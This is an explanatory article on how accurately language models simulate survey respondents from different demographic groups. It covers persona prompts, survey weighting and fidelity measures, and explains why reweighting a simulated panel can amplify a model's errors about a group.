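# Unequal accuracy of language-model survey simulations across demographic groups, and how reweighting can enlarge the error

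## Simulated respondents, survey weights and value targets

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer a question as a described person would. Researchers assemble panels of hundreds or thousands of simulated respondents and pool their answers, as pollsters do with a sample of people. They use these panels to test questionnaires, forecast elections and estimate the views of people whom surveys tend to miss. A few have also used the pooled answers to set what an AI model should prefer. Like an ordinary poll, a simulated panel can include too few people from some group, and researchers usually correct this as pollsters do, by giving that group's answers more weight.

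In April 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released a million invented Korean adults, each with a sex, an age, a province and a written description. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared them with the population register for the same month. People aged 70 and over made up 15.17% of the invented adults and 16.30% of the registered ones. If a researcher had a language model answer a question about pensions as each of the million, they would correct for this shortfall by multiplying every older persona's answer by 16.30/15.17, or about 1.07. The correction is sound if the model answers as older Koreans do, but otherwise it gives the model's mistakes about them roughly 7% more weight.

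### Making a simulated respondent

In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) start with the distribution of traits in the group they want to imitate. They draw one set of traits for an invented person, write those traits into a prompt with a survey question, and record the model's answer. They repeat this 5,441 times. The traits are race or ethnicity, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, and whether the person talks about politics with family and friends.

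The persona prompt describes the person the model should answer as. Some researchers write it as a first-person backstory, with plain statements about the speaker's politics, race, sex and age. Others write a mock interview in which the earlier answers supply the traits and the last question is left for the model to answer. A third style adds a paragraph or more of invented biography.

Researchers also have to choose how to read the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they can either sample an answer at random according to those probabilities or use the probabilities directly. Suppose the model puts 70% on "yes" for each of a thousand personas. Sampling gives roughly 700 yeses, and adding up the probabilities gives exactly 700. But many studies count any probability above one half as a "yes", which would make all thousand answers "yes".

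*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) points to a version of this problem. It emulates American voters by querying the model several times per voter and taking the majority answer. A change in the model's probability of giving an answer then has no effect unless that probability crosses one half, which flips the vote. Repeated queries smooth out random variation but can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

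### Silicon sampling

The name "silicon sampling" comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, a paper by political and computer scientists at Brigham Young University. They began from an obvious difficulty. A language model learns from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are no cross-section of any electorate, so a model asked how people vote will reflect whoever happened to write. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. The overall chance of a vote is then

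P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

summed over all backstories. The second factor, how common each kind of person is, comes out wrong if it comes from internet text. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the backstories of actual participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large academic survey of US voters, and made one silicon subject for each human one. The first factor, how a person of that kind votes, still came from the model, which was OpenAI's GPT-3. They were open about the condition this imposes: the method works as long as the model gets that factor right.

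For the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, they had GPT-3 complete a sentence beginning "In 2016, I voted for" (or the matching year) and compared the result with the vote that the real person reported. They measured agreement with the tetrachoric correlation, which is used for two binary variables and assumes that each reflects a continuous variable split at a threshold. Its maximum of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation.

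| ANES respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Strong partisans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weak partisans | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The top row made the paper famous, but the bottom row shows the first problem. In 2020 the model's guess about a political independent matched the person's vote 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Argyle and colleagues treat this as a lone exception and note that independents are conflicted, uninterested in politics and hard for anyone to predict. That is fair, but the backstory also stated the person's party. Party alone is almost enough to predict a strong Republican's vote, while predicting an independent's vote requires other information.

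A high correlation doesn't guarantee the right total. In 2020, the year with the highest correlation, Trump's vote share was 47.2% in the GPT-3 simulation and 41.2% in the human sample.

The idea spread quickly. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) counts more than 1,300 citations of the paper since its journal publication in 2023. Tests of newer models have not settled whether it works. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slow way of drawing samples from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and found the quick one at least as faithful, though both still differed meaningfully from the human samples. Qi and colleagues simulated the same three elections again with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, this time leaving party out of the profile. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes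 correctly but missed some groups' vote shares by 10 percentage points or more.

### Survey weights

Silicon sampling borrows its correction from survey research, which has used it for much longer. A survey has a target population, the people it is supposed to describe, and a sampling frame, the list or method researchers use to reach them, such as a university's alumni records or randomly dialled phone numbers. Frames miss some people, and many of those reached don't reply, so some groups are usually overrepresented among the people who answer and others underrepresented.

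Survey weights correct for differences between the makeup of a sample and that of the population. In the simplest case, a group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. *Non-probability samples*, a section of the textbook Bit by Bit, describes a poll of Xbox users taken before the 2012 US election. People aged 18 to 29 were 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate, so weighting by age alone would give each of their answers a weight of about 0.29. The raw answers pointed to a strong win for Mitt Romney, who lost. The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 groups and estimated support for Barack Obama in each, drawing on data from similar groups where they had almost no respondents. They then averaged the estimates, weighting each by the group's known size. The result was very close to the actual vote.

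Survey statisticians use the word post-stratification for weighting by cells that don't overlap and that together cover the whole population, such as women in their thirties living in Seoul. Each cell then counts for exactly its known share:

pooled answer = Σ (cell's share of the population × average answer in the cell).

*Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?* (Kolenikov, 2016) works through an invented survey of university alumni. Of the 10,000 people who took a bachelor's degree in 2007, 414 replied, so each reply represents about 24 people. Of the 3,500 who took a graduate degree in 2012, 324 replied, so each represents about 11. Kolenikov advises against weighting on any cell with fewer than 50 respondents, because a few people can end up with enormous weights.

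Pollsters use raking when they know the population totals for each trait separately but not the size of every cell, which is often the case. As Pew Research Center describes it, the pollster adjusts the weights until the split between men and women is right, then adjusts them again until the education groups are right. The second step may upset the first, so the pollster repeats the cycle until both are right. Pew and many other pollsters rake routinely. Combinations of traits can still be slightly off after raking. When Kolenikov rakes the alumni survey, the 2007 bachelor's graduates come to 9,954 people instead of 10,000.

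Both methods assume that, within a cell, the people who were reached answer like the people who weren't. The alumni example shows how this can fail. The survey approached 480 men and 520 women among the 2007 graduates, and 153 men and 261 women replied. The weights depend only on year and degree, so the weighted cell is still 37% male when it should be close to half. If men and women answer the question differently, the estimate will be off, and the error can't be detected from the weights.

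Bit by Bit explains that a given estimate strictly needs only that willingness to respond be unrelated to the answer within each cell. Even this condition can fail. People who do volunteer work are also more willing to take surveys, so surveys overstate volunteering both before and after weighting. Pew cites two studies of online opt-in polls, in which real people gave their own answers. Demographic weighting often barely reduced the bias in those polls and in some cases increased it.

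### Three ways to weight a simulated group

Researchers can weight simulated respondents before the survey by drawing personas in census proportions. One way to do this is to copy real survey participants one by one, as Argyle and colleagues did. Sun and colleagues instead drew each trait separately from the group's overall totals. This requires no individual records, but it ignores how traits are related, so some of the personas combine a party and an ideology that rarely occur together. Ten such panels gave Joe Biden between 56.6% and 58.0% of the 2020 vote, compared with 58.9% among the real respondents and 55.6% among the one-by-one copies. The less realistic personas produced the more accurate total, which is a reason to be wary of treating an accurate total as evidence that the individual personas are accurate.

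The second way is to leave the panel as it is and weight the answers afterwards. For the Korean personas, Song and Hong computed a weight for each of 204 cells of sex, age group and province. The weights ran from 0.87 to 1.24, which is mild by polling standards. They also found that the shortage of old people depended on the date of the population register used for comparison. The personas' share of over-70s nearly matched the register for January 2025 (15.17% against 15.20%), but Korea aged over the next fifteen months. Anyone who reweights a panel therefore has to specify both the target population and the date it was counted.

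On average, these two methods give the same result, because drawing twice as many personas from a group is equivalent to doubling each persona's weight.

Thirdly, a researcher may deliberately give small groups more weight than their population share. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated Europeans, 500 for each of 28 countries, to compare the countries on an equal footing. They warn that the pooled figures don't describe Europe as a whole. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written comments on proposed US federal rules, gives its personas equal weight when pooling them. Weighting them by who really files comments would give about 60% of the total weight to one persona, the private individual, and leave the rest to labor unions, law firms and others. Such weights reflect a judgment about how much each group should count, so they can't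 be checked against a census as a population estimate can.

In a human survey, the few members of a small group who reply must represent many others, which makes the estimate noisy. A researcher using a language model can simulate another thousand members of the group for very little money and almost eliminate this noise. But these simulated respondents all come from the same model, so they share its errors about the group.

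### Correct proportions, wrong answers

Weighting a human survey assumes that the people reached in a cell resemble those not reached. A simulated panel reaches nobody, so weighting it assumes instead that the model's answers resemble those of the cell's real members. Song and Hong call demographic matching necessary but not sufficient, because every cell can have exactly the right size while the answers inside it are wrong.

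Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, call the two failures "wrong WHO" and "wrong WHAT". Their example is a company forecasting demand for a household product. If its simulated panel contains too many young urban shoppers, that is "wrong WHO", which reweighting can fix. It produces composition error, the part of the pooled error that comes from counting groups in the wrong proportions. If the model also makes young urban shoppers keener to buy than they really are, that is "wrong WHAT", which reweighting cannot fix. It produces response error, the part that comes from wrong answers within groups.

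Response error can be very large. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to put eight policy questions to 640 personas from the same Korean collection, four for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Compared group by group with national surveys, the simulated answers were off by 29 percentage points on average. Reweighting the panel to match the surveys' composition barely changed the results. On the work and family question, for example, practically every persona chose a position that 61% of real Koreans chose, and no plausible set of weights could bring near-unanimity down to 61%. Five other models did about as badly, with errors ranging from 23 to 31 points across all six.

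A forecaster can check an estimate against later sales or votes. Checking is harder when the pooled answers serve as a value target, a set of preferences that developers train a model to match. Such a target is appealing because it replaces the developers' own preferences, or whatever the model picked up in training, with those of a broad public. Simulated people can also answer thousands of questions that no real assembly would have time for. *Utility Engineering* (2025) built a value target from the votes of a simulated citizen assembly with profiles drawn from the US census.

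## What it means to simulate a group faithfully

A value target built from simulated votes inherits every mistake in those votes. To judge such a target, a developer has to know its simulation fidelity, which is how closely the simulated answers for each group match the answers that the group's real members give. Researchers measure fidelity in several ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Some of the dispute over which groups models simulate badly comes from treating different measures as if they were the same.

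Default agreement is how close a model's answers are to a group's when the prompt names no group. If a model answers questions about guns much as rural Texans do, its default agreement with them on those questions is high. Steerability is how close the answers are when a persona prompt asks the model to respond as a member of the group. Both measures compare the model with one group at a time. A separate test is whether the simulation reproduces the differences between groups. If young adults are lonelier than pensioners, simulated young adults should be lonelier than simulated pensioners by about the same amount.

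Some of the best-known findings in this field concern default agreement, meaning how closely a model's answers match a group's when the prompt specifies no persona. Simulated panels use persona prompts, so researchers can learn little about them from default agreement.

### The OpinionQA score

Much of the later work borrows its measure from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls of Americans, named the collection OpinionQA, and put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer letter, dropped the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They could then compare this distribution with the real answers of 60 demographic groups, using the formula

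alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)].

N is the number of answer options. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of movement that turns one distribution into the other when neighbouring options are one step apart. The largest possible distance is N − 1 steps, so alignment runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means a perfect match.

Suppose a poll asks how much people worry about crime, and the answers come out like this:

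| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Younger people | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Model | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |

To match older people's answers, 10% of the model's answers have to move one step, from "a fair amount" to "a great deal". W is therefore 0.1, and the alignment is 1 − 0.1/3, or about 0.97. To match younger people's answers, the model's answers have to move 0.85 of a step on average, so the alignment is 1 − 0.85/3, or about 0.72.

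Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because the options have an order. If everyone in a group says they worry "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. A measure that only counted mismatches would give both models the same score. The drawback is that a model never scores very low if it spreads its answers evenly across the options. With 25% on each of the four, it scores at least 0.5 against any group.

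An alignment of 0.8 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and has to be judged against how closely groups of people match. Santurkar and colleagues found that each of the 60 groups matched the American public as a whole better than any of the nine models did. They also found that most of the models matched the public only about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

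They measured steerability with the same formula, on 500 contentious questions and 22 groups. They described each group to the model through its answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept whichever of the three versions came closest to the group's real answers. This favors the models, because a researcher without the real answers couldn't pick the closest version. Even so, the gains were modest. Most models moved closer to all the groups by a similar factor, so the disparities between groups remained.

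### One answer for everyone

In the crime example, the model scores 0.97 for older people and 0.72 for younger ones. This gap alone doesn't show that the model represents the old and neglects the young, because the model could give the same answers whether the persona prompt describes a pensioner, a student or a Korean farmer. Its steerability for older people would then also be 0.97, even though the prompt had no effect and the model simulated no one. Older people would score higher only because they happen to hold the answer the model always gives, and on the next question younger people might hold it instead.

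A high score for a group doesn't show that the model has simulated that group, even with a persona prompt, because the model's answers must also change in the right direction when the group changes.

Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, tested this with a European survey from 2022. It measured loneliness on a scale from 3 to 9. In France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, people aged 18 to 34 were lonelier on average than people aged 65 or over, by between 0.89 and 1.30 points. Three models then answered the same questions as members of each age group in each country. These are the results for France:

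| France | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65+ | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 5.05 | 4.06 | −1.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 5.09 | 6.02 | +0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.43 | 5.19 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.34 | 3.40 | −0.93 |

Mistral's model estimated loneliness almost exactly for young French people but was off by nearly two points for older ones, which reversed the gap between them. It also reversed the gap in Italy and Poland. Terra, an OpenAI model, reversed the gap in Italy and Poland and shrank it in France and Sweden. DeepSeek's model kept the right order in all four countries. In France it underestimated the loneliness of both age groups by about 0.7 points, so the errors cancelled and the gap was almost exactly right. Its French results would therefore suit a study of the age gap, but not an estimate of how many French people are lonely. DeepSeek's figures for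 older people are also a little uncertain, because one of the three prompt wordings produced only 41 to 44 usable answers out of 50.

Li and colleagues also asked each model to estimate the distribution of scores in an age group directly, without playing a member of it. With this method, Terra's French gap was −0.95, very near the truth. Apparently the model can produce the right difference but fails to when it answers as a person. But the two procedures also differ in the form of the answer, so the experiment can't show whether the role-play itself causes the error.

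### Machine bias

The model with one answer for everyone is hypothetical, but several real models come close to it, and this is the basis of the main objection to reported gaps between groups. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found that a model's answers lean strongly one way on each topic, hardly change with the person it is told to simulate, and lean in an unrelated direction on the next topic. They call this machine bias. They agree with critics of silicon sampling that models can't replace survey respondents, but they think the critics' usual reason is wrong. That reason is social bias, meaning that a model's answers favor the views of some group, such as the rich or the liberal.

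They tested it on the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, using three waves between 1995 and 2018 from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States. They divided the respondents by country, wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and merged the rarest combinations until every cell held at least 20 people. That left 687 cells for most questions. The persona prompts were mock interviews ending with a question about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance or trust in other people. For each cell, they compared the model's distribution of answers with the survey's. Their distance measure equals W / (N − 1), so subtracting it from one gives the OpinionQA score for a single question.

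da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, later reran the analysis on the original outputs, reproduced the published results, and set out what they rest on. Most of the predictions were mediocre or worse by the study's own grading. A simple linear model that predicted each cell from its demographics did better than the language models, which only slightly beat a random shuffling of the survey answers. On happiness, the typical distance between two cells was 0.115 in the survey and 0.033 in the answers of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. And a cell's distance from the model's average answer explained much of the model's error for that cell, in some cases more than 90% of the variation. It contributed more than the demographic traits did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question.

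One would expect that last result from a model that barely reacts to the persona. If every cell gets nearly the same answer, a cell's error is how far its real members are from that answer.

On its own, the result can't rule out social bias. A model that gave everyone the answers of wealthy liberals would produce it too, since its errors would also equal each cell's distance from a fixed answer. Under social bias, the same groups should stay near the model's answer from one question to the next, whereas under machine bias the groups near it should change. A 2024 version of the paper, quoted at length in the reading notes *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), requires anyone alleging social bias to show both that the model's answers are wrong and that it consistently favours a group. That is reasonable, but four questions are few for establishing that the direction of the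 error is random, and the machine-bias account depends on that randomness as much as on the lack of variation.

The dispute matters to anyone who weights a panel. If a model simulates the same groups badly on every topic, a researcher can know in advance which answers to distrust, but if the groups vary by topic, the researcher has to check each topic separately.

### Groups whose answers are close to uniform

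Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) raise a related objection in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The questions ask for plain facts such as the respondent's sex, whether they have health insurance, and whether they have given birth in the past year. People's answers are much more evenly split on some of these questions than on others. Americans split almost equally on sex, while nearly everyone says no to the question about giving birth. If a model's answers reflect some human population, they should show the same contrast.

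When the researchers used the survey's own order of answers, the results depended heavily on the labels, because every model markedly favoured or avoided whichever answer was labelled A. The smaller models did this especially strongly. The researchers therefore repeated each question with the answers in different orders, using every possible order where practical, and averaged the results. After this averaging, base models, which have only been trained to predict text, divided their answers almost equally among the options on every question. Models further trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but their answers were not consistently closer to those of real Americans. GPT-4 came closest, but on 19 of the 25 questions its answers were still nearer to an equal split than to the census figures.

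A model that splits its answers equally among the options will seem to agree most with the most divided group. In the crime example, putting 25% on every option gives an alignment of 0.90 with younger people and 0.75 with older people. The model now appears to represent the young, even though its answers contain no information about them.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the closer a group's own answers were to uniform, the better the models appeared to match it. This held across the 50 states in the census data, in the polls behind OpinionQA and in two international collections of surveys. They point out that the groups Santurkar and colleagues had reported as best matched by base models, such as people on low incomes and political moderates, have the most evenly divided answers in the OpinionQA polls. People over 65 and the widowed, whom every model matched poorly, have the least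 evenly divided answers in their categories. The original explanation was that the training text, or the people who rated the models' answers, underrepresented certain groups. That may still be true, but the scores don't establish it.

This objection has two limits. The questions named no group, so the results undermine claims about default agreement but don't test steerability. Many newer models also don't spread their answers evenly across the options. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the nine models in the OpinionQA study, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and Jang and colleagues' simulated Koreans were nearly unanimous on some questions. Such a model should do worst where people are most divided, which reverses the original prediction. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) reports this pattern for GPT-3.5-Turbo.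 The model failed to match more demographic groups on questions where human answers were more varied, and it failed to match nearly all of them on the most divisive questions.

The more general point still holds, and it covers machine bias as well. Any fixed answer, whether spread evenly across the options or concentrated on one, will agree best with the groups whose own answers happen to be near it.

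This also makes agreement among models hard to interpret. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) scored how well the stated views of ten models matched those of individual Europeans in a survey. The models' average scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, but the groups that scored above or below average were similar from model to model. This is evidence against each model's errors being arbitrary. A social bias shared by all the models would produce this pattern, but so would safe, middling answers from every model, because the groups themselves differ in how divided they are and how far they stand from the average.

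### Scoring the differences between groups

da Silva and colleagues designed their framework to separate these possibilities. They compute three scores for every question, using the same distance as Boelaert and colleagues.

- Accuracy is one minus the average distance between a cell's simulated answers and its real ones.
- Adaptability compares how far apart the cells are. They take the median distance between pairs of simulated cells and divide it by the median distance between pairs of real cells. If the ratio is above 1, they invert it, so that halving the real variation and doubling it both score 0.5.
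- Structure is the rank correlation between the two sets of pairwise distances. It is high when the cells that are most alike in the survey are also most alike in the simulation. They count a negative correlation as 0.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores (the cube root of their product), so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. A separate measure compares the average simulated answer with the average real answer, because a model can get that average right without distinguishing any groups.

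Their worked example has three equally large groups, A, B and C, whose average positions on a scale from 0 to 10 are 4, 5 and 6. Three imaginary models all reproduce the pooled distribution of answers perfectly:

| What the model does | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every group the pooled answers | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts the groups too far apart | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
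| Swaps the answers of B and C | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The other two scores distinguish these models where accuracy can't. But a model can reverse two groups and still get a high overall score. Suppose another model swaps the answers of A and C, the groups at opposite ends of the scale. All the distances between pairs stay the same, because B is equally far from both. Adaptability and structure are therefore perfect, accuracy falls only to 0.87, and the overall score is 0.95, higher than for any of the other models. Structure measures how closely groups resemble each other, regardless of which side of the scale each is on. It can therefore miss a reversal like the one in Mistral's loneliness answers, so a researcher still has to check the direction of each gap, as Li and colleagues did.

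They applied the scores to the four questions and 687 cells of the machine-bias study. Each result covers one model version, one question and one way of reading the answer, either from the model's probabilities or from sampled full replies. Across 164 such combinations, the median accuracy score was 0.832 and the median structure score was 0.060. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of them.

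They then compared the language model's accuracy with that of a baseline that ignores demographics and predicts the average survey answer for every cell. The baseline scored between 0.848 and 0.915, depending on the question, and matched or beat the model in 157 of the 164 combinations. In the median case, the model's error was 56% larger than the baseline's. The baseline has an advantage because it starts from the correct average, which the model has to estimate. But a researcher with a national poll also has that average, and on these questions would mostly have done better to use it for every group than to use a model to estimate each group's answer.

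The models that varied their answers more did not do much better either. Of the 52 combinations that used newer models in their original form, nine showed more variation between groups than the survey did. The correlation behind the structure score exceeded 0.1 in only one of those nine, so the persona prompts were changing the answers, but mostly for the wrong groups.

Two features of the study make its headline figures look worse than the state of the art. First, most of the models are small. The open ones, apart from Mixtral, have between about 2 and 31 billion parameters. Of the 164 combinations, 96 use versions that da Silva and colleagues had further trained on German or Mexican survey answers, and only four use GPT-5.6 Terra. Second, the survey cells average only about 39 people each, so part of the measured difference between any two cells is sampling noise, and even a perfect model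 couldn't reach a structure score of 1.

However, noise can't be the whole explanation. On religious attendance, Terra reached an overall score of 0.726, which is possible only if its structure score was at least 0.38. OpenAI's older GPT-3 scored zero on the same question. So the survey contains a pattern that a model can pick up, and Terra, the larger and newer model, picked up a good deal of it. Progress was uneven, though. Terra scored 0.416 on trust, 0.373 on happiness and 0.270 on political ideology, and GPT-3 had done slightly better on ideology. The demographic-free baseline was at least as accurate as Terra on all four questions.

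A faithful simulation may also need to reproduce how answers to different questions are related, which this framework does not measure. For example, a researcher may want to know whether people who attend church often are also more trusting. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, therefore check whether simulated answers reproduce the correlations between questions as well as the distribution of answers to each.

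### Checks on a claimed gap between groups

Evidence that a model simulates one group worse than another should come from prompts that ask for each group, because a gap in how well the model's default answers match each group may only show whose views those answers resemble. It also helps to run the same prompt without naming the group. Li and colleagues did this by deleting the sentence that gave the respondent's age, and found that including it didn't consistently make the group averages more accurate. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores models by how far they improve on an equal split of answers, found that scores fell when the prompt specified a demographic group instead of a general population. It used groups that differ sharply from one another, so the fall is probably close to the worst case.

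Researchers should also check that the gap remains when they compare the model's score for each group with that of a baseline that uses no language model. The choice of baseline depends on which explanation they want to rule out. Predicting an equal split of answers tests whether a group scores well merely because its members are divided. Predicting the overall survey average for everyone tests whether it scores well because its members are typical. If the model does no better than these baselines for either group, the gap reflects differences between the people and is no evidence that the model simulates one group better than the other.

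A stricter baseline looks up how people with the same traits answered in an existing survey. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) points out that studies predicting individual answers usually omit this comparison, so readers can't tell whether the language model improves on this lookup. Another baseline ignores demographics and predicts answers from how similar the questions are in meaning. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared this baseline with three language models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the language models didn't always do better.

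Finally, a general claim about a group needs evidence from many topics. Santurkar and colleagues found the group that each model matched best overall, then calculated the share of 23 topics on which the same group came first. Averaged over traits such as income, religion and ideology, this share ranged from 39% to 62% across models. For a trait with five groups, chance alone would give about 20%, so the models' leanings were not random, but they were not dependable across topics either. Two of the models that leaned liberal overall matched conservatives best on religion. Part of the consistency could also come from the effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe, since some groups may be more divided than others on most topics.

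The claim that Mistral Small 4 overstates loneliness among older Italians is narrow enough to support with only the loneliness survey and a few wordings of the prompt. A broader claim, such as that a model is biased toward liberals, requires showing the same lean across many topics. The narrower claim is also more useful to someone about to weight a simulated panel on loneliness.

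## Which groups are simulated less accurately

Most published findings about unequal fidelity compare broad groups across dozens of questions. Researchers report, for example, that models match liberals better than conservatives, or graduates better than people with less schooling. Much of this evidence concerns default agreement, which is measured without a persona prompt. Fewer studies compare groups using persona prompts, and their results are less consistent.

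### Feedback training and American opinion

Santurkar and colleagues measured language models' default agreement with 60 American groups. The base models they tested came closest to people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's newer models, which it had trained further on human feedback (examples and ratings from paid workers), came closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income people. The scores below are for davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, the newest feedback-trained OpenAI model in the study.

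| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The model text-davinci-003 is further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals and the rich, so the common summary that feedback training moved the models toward rich liberals is wrong. Agreement fell least for those two groups. The income gap is also small. Under text-davinci-003, agreement with the richest and poorest groups differs by 0.016, while agreement with the poorest group fell by 0.109 from davinci to text-davinci-003.

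The effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues described could explain part of the reversal. Davinci's answers are spread fairly evenly across the options, which matches divided groups such as moderates and people on low incomes, while text-davinci-003 nearly always gives the same answer, which matches them poorly. The pattern for income could therefore reverse without any change in whose views the model reflects. This explanation works less well for age. A model that nearly always gives the same answer might be expected to match older people, who are less divided, yet text-davinci-003 matched them poorly too.

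All nine models had low scores for people over 65, widowed people, Mormons, and people who often attend religious services. Disparities remained when the prompt named a group, and were smallest for text-davinci-002. These models are now several generations old.

### A gap that balanced training data left open

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, came closer to testing a simulated panel by describing individual voters to a model and checking whether it could predict each voter's choices. Their data came from Brazucracia, a website where volunteers chose between pairs of policy proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals, most of them from the programs of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro.

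The researchers randomly split the participants in half. They fine-tuned six models (trained them further) on one half's choices, then used them to predict the other half's. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B. Each prompt gave the voter's sex, ideology, education, age group and place of residence, then offered two proposals, such as fighting illegal mining or expanding privatization. The training data included every pair in both orders.

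Llama-2 was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also beat a simple rule that assigns left-wing voters to Lula's proposals and conservatives to Bolsonaro's in 21 of 24 comparisons.

The volunteers included more liberals than conservatives ("liberal" here means left-wing). A model trained on them would see more liberal choices and might predict liberals better for that reason alone. To rule this out, Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on balanced data. If the training half held 70 people from one group and 30 from another, they kept the 30 and drew 30 of the 70 at random. These are the results after balancing:

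| Trait | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| Ideology | Higher for liberals than for conservatives or centrists in all six |
| Education | Higher for college-educated people in all six |
| Age | Higher for the youngest quarter than for the oldest in three, no clear difference in three |
| Sex | Higher for women in three, higher for men in two, no clear difference in one |

Gudiño and colleagues didn't test why the gaps survived balancing, but two things might explain it. First, balancing equalizes the number of examples by discarding some. In the 70-and-30 case, the model is trained on fewer liberals than before and still only 30 conservatives, so it learns nothing more about conservatives. Second, the fine-tuning changed only about 12% of each model's parameters. Whatever the model had learned about Brazilian liberals and conservatives from its original training text was still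 there.

Some groups are also harder to predict from the traits in the prompt. Suppose 80% of liberals prefer curbing tax evasion to expanding privatization, while 60% of conservatives prefer the opposite. A model given only a person's ideology can predict the choices of at most 80% of liberals and 60% of conservatives correctly. More examples of conservatives would help it estimate the 60% figure more exactly, but its best guess would still be wrong for 40% of them. The 20-point gap in accuracy would therefore remain even if the model had estimated both groups' preferences perfectly.

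The researchers balanced one trait at a time. A sample with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives can still contain too many graduates, so the ideology gap may partly reflect the education gap.

The agreement among the six models is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because all six predicted the same people. There were about 133 of them (half of 267), and a minority were conservatives. If those conservatives happened to make unusual choices, every model would do badly on them. The result is still the most direct evidence that models given a persona prompt predict liberals and graduates better, but it comes from a small group of volunteers and mostly small, old models.

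### Religion and social class

*SimBench*, on which scores fell when the prompt named a demographic group, covers far more people and questions. That test used 6,343 combinations of group and question from five large surveys in Africa, Europe, Latin America, the United States and elsewhere. A perfect match would score 100, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on the benchmark as a whole. *SimBench* reports these average losses by trait:

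| Trait named in the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

These steerability results don't show which side of each divide the models get wrong. The loss for religious practice could come from devout people, secular people or both. The order of the traits may also partly reflect how much opinions differ along each one. A model that gave every group the same answers would have its largest losses on the most divisive traits, so religion could top the list even if the models have no particular weakness in simulating religious people.

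*People Are Not Just Their Countries* shows the direction of the religious gap by measuring default agreement, which is how closely a model's answers match people's when the prompt names no group. The researchers put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each question 20 times, took the model's most common answer, and measured how far it was from the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. They dropped eight questions that at least one model wouldn't answer. Scores run from 0 to 1.

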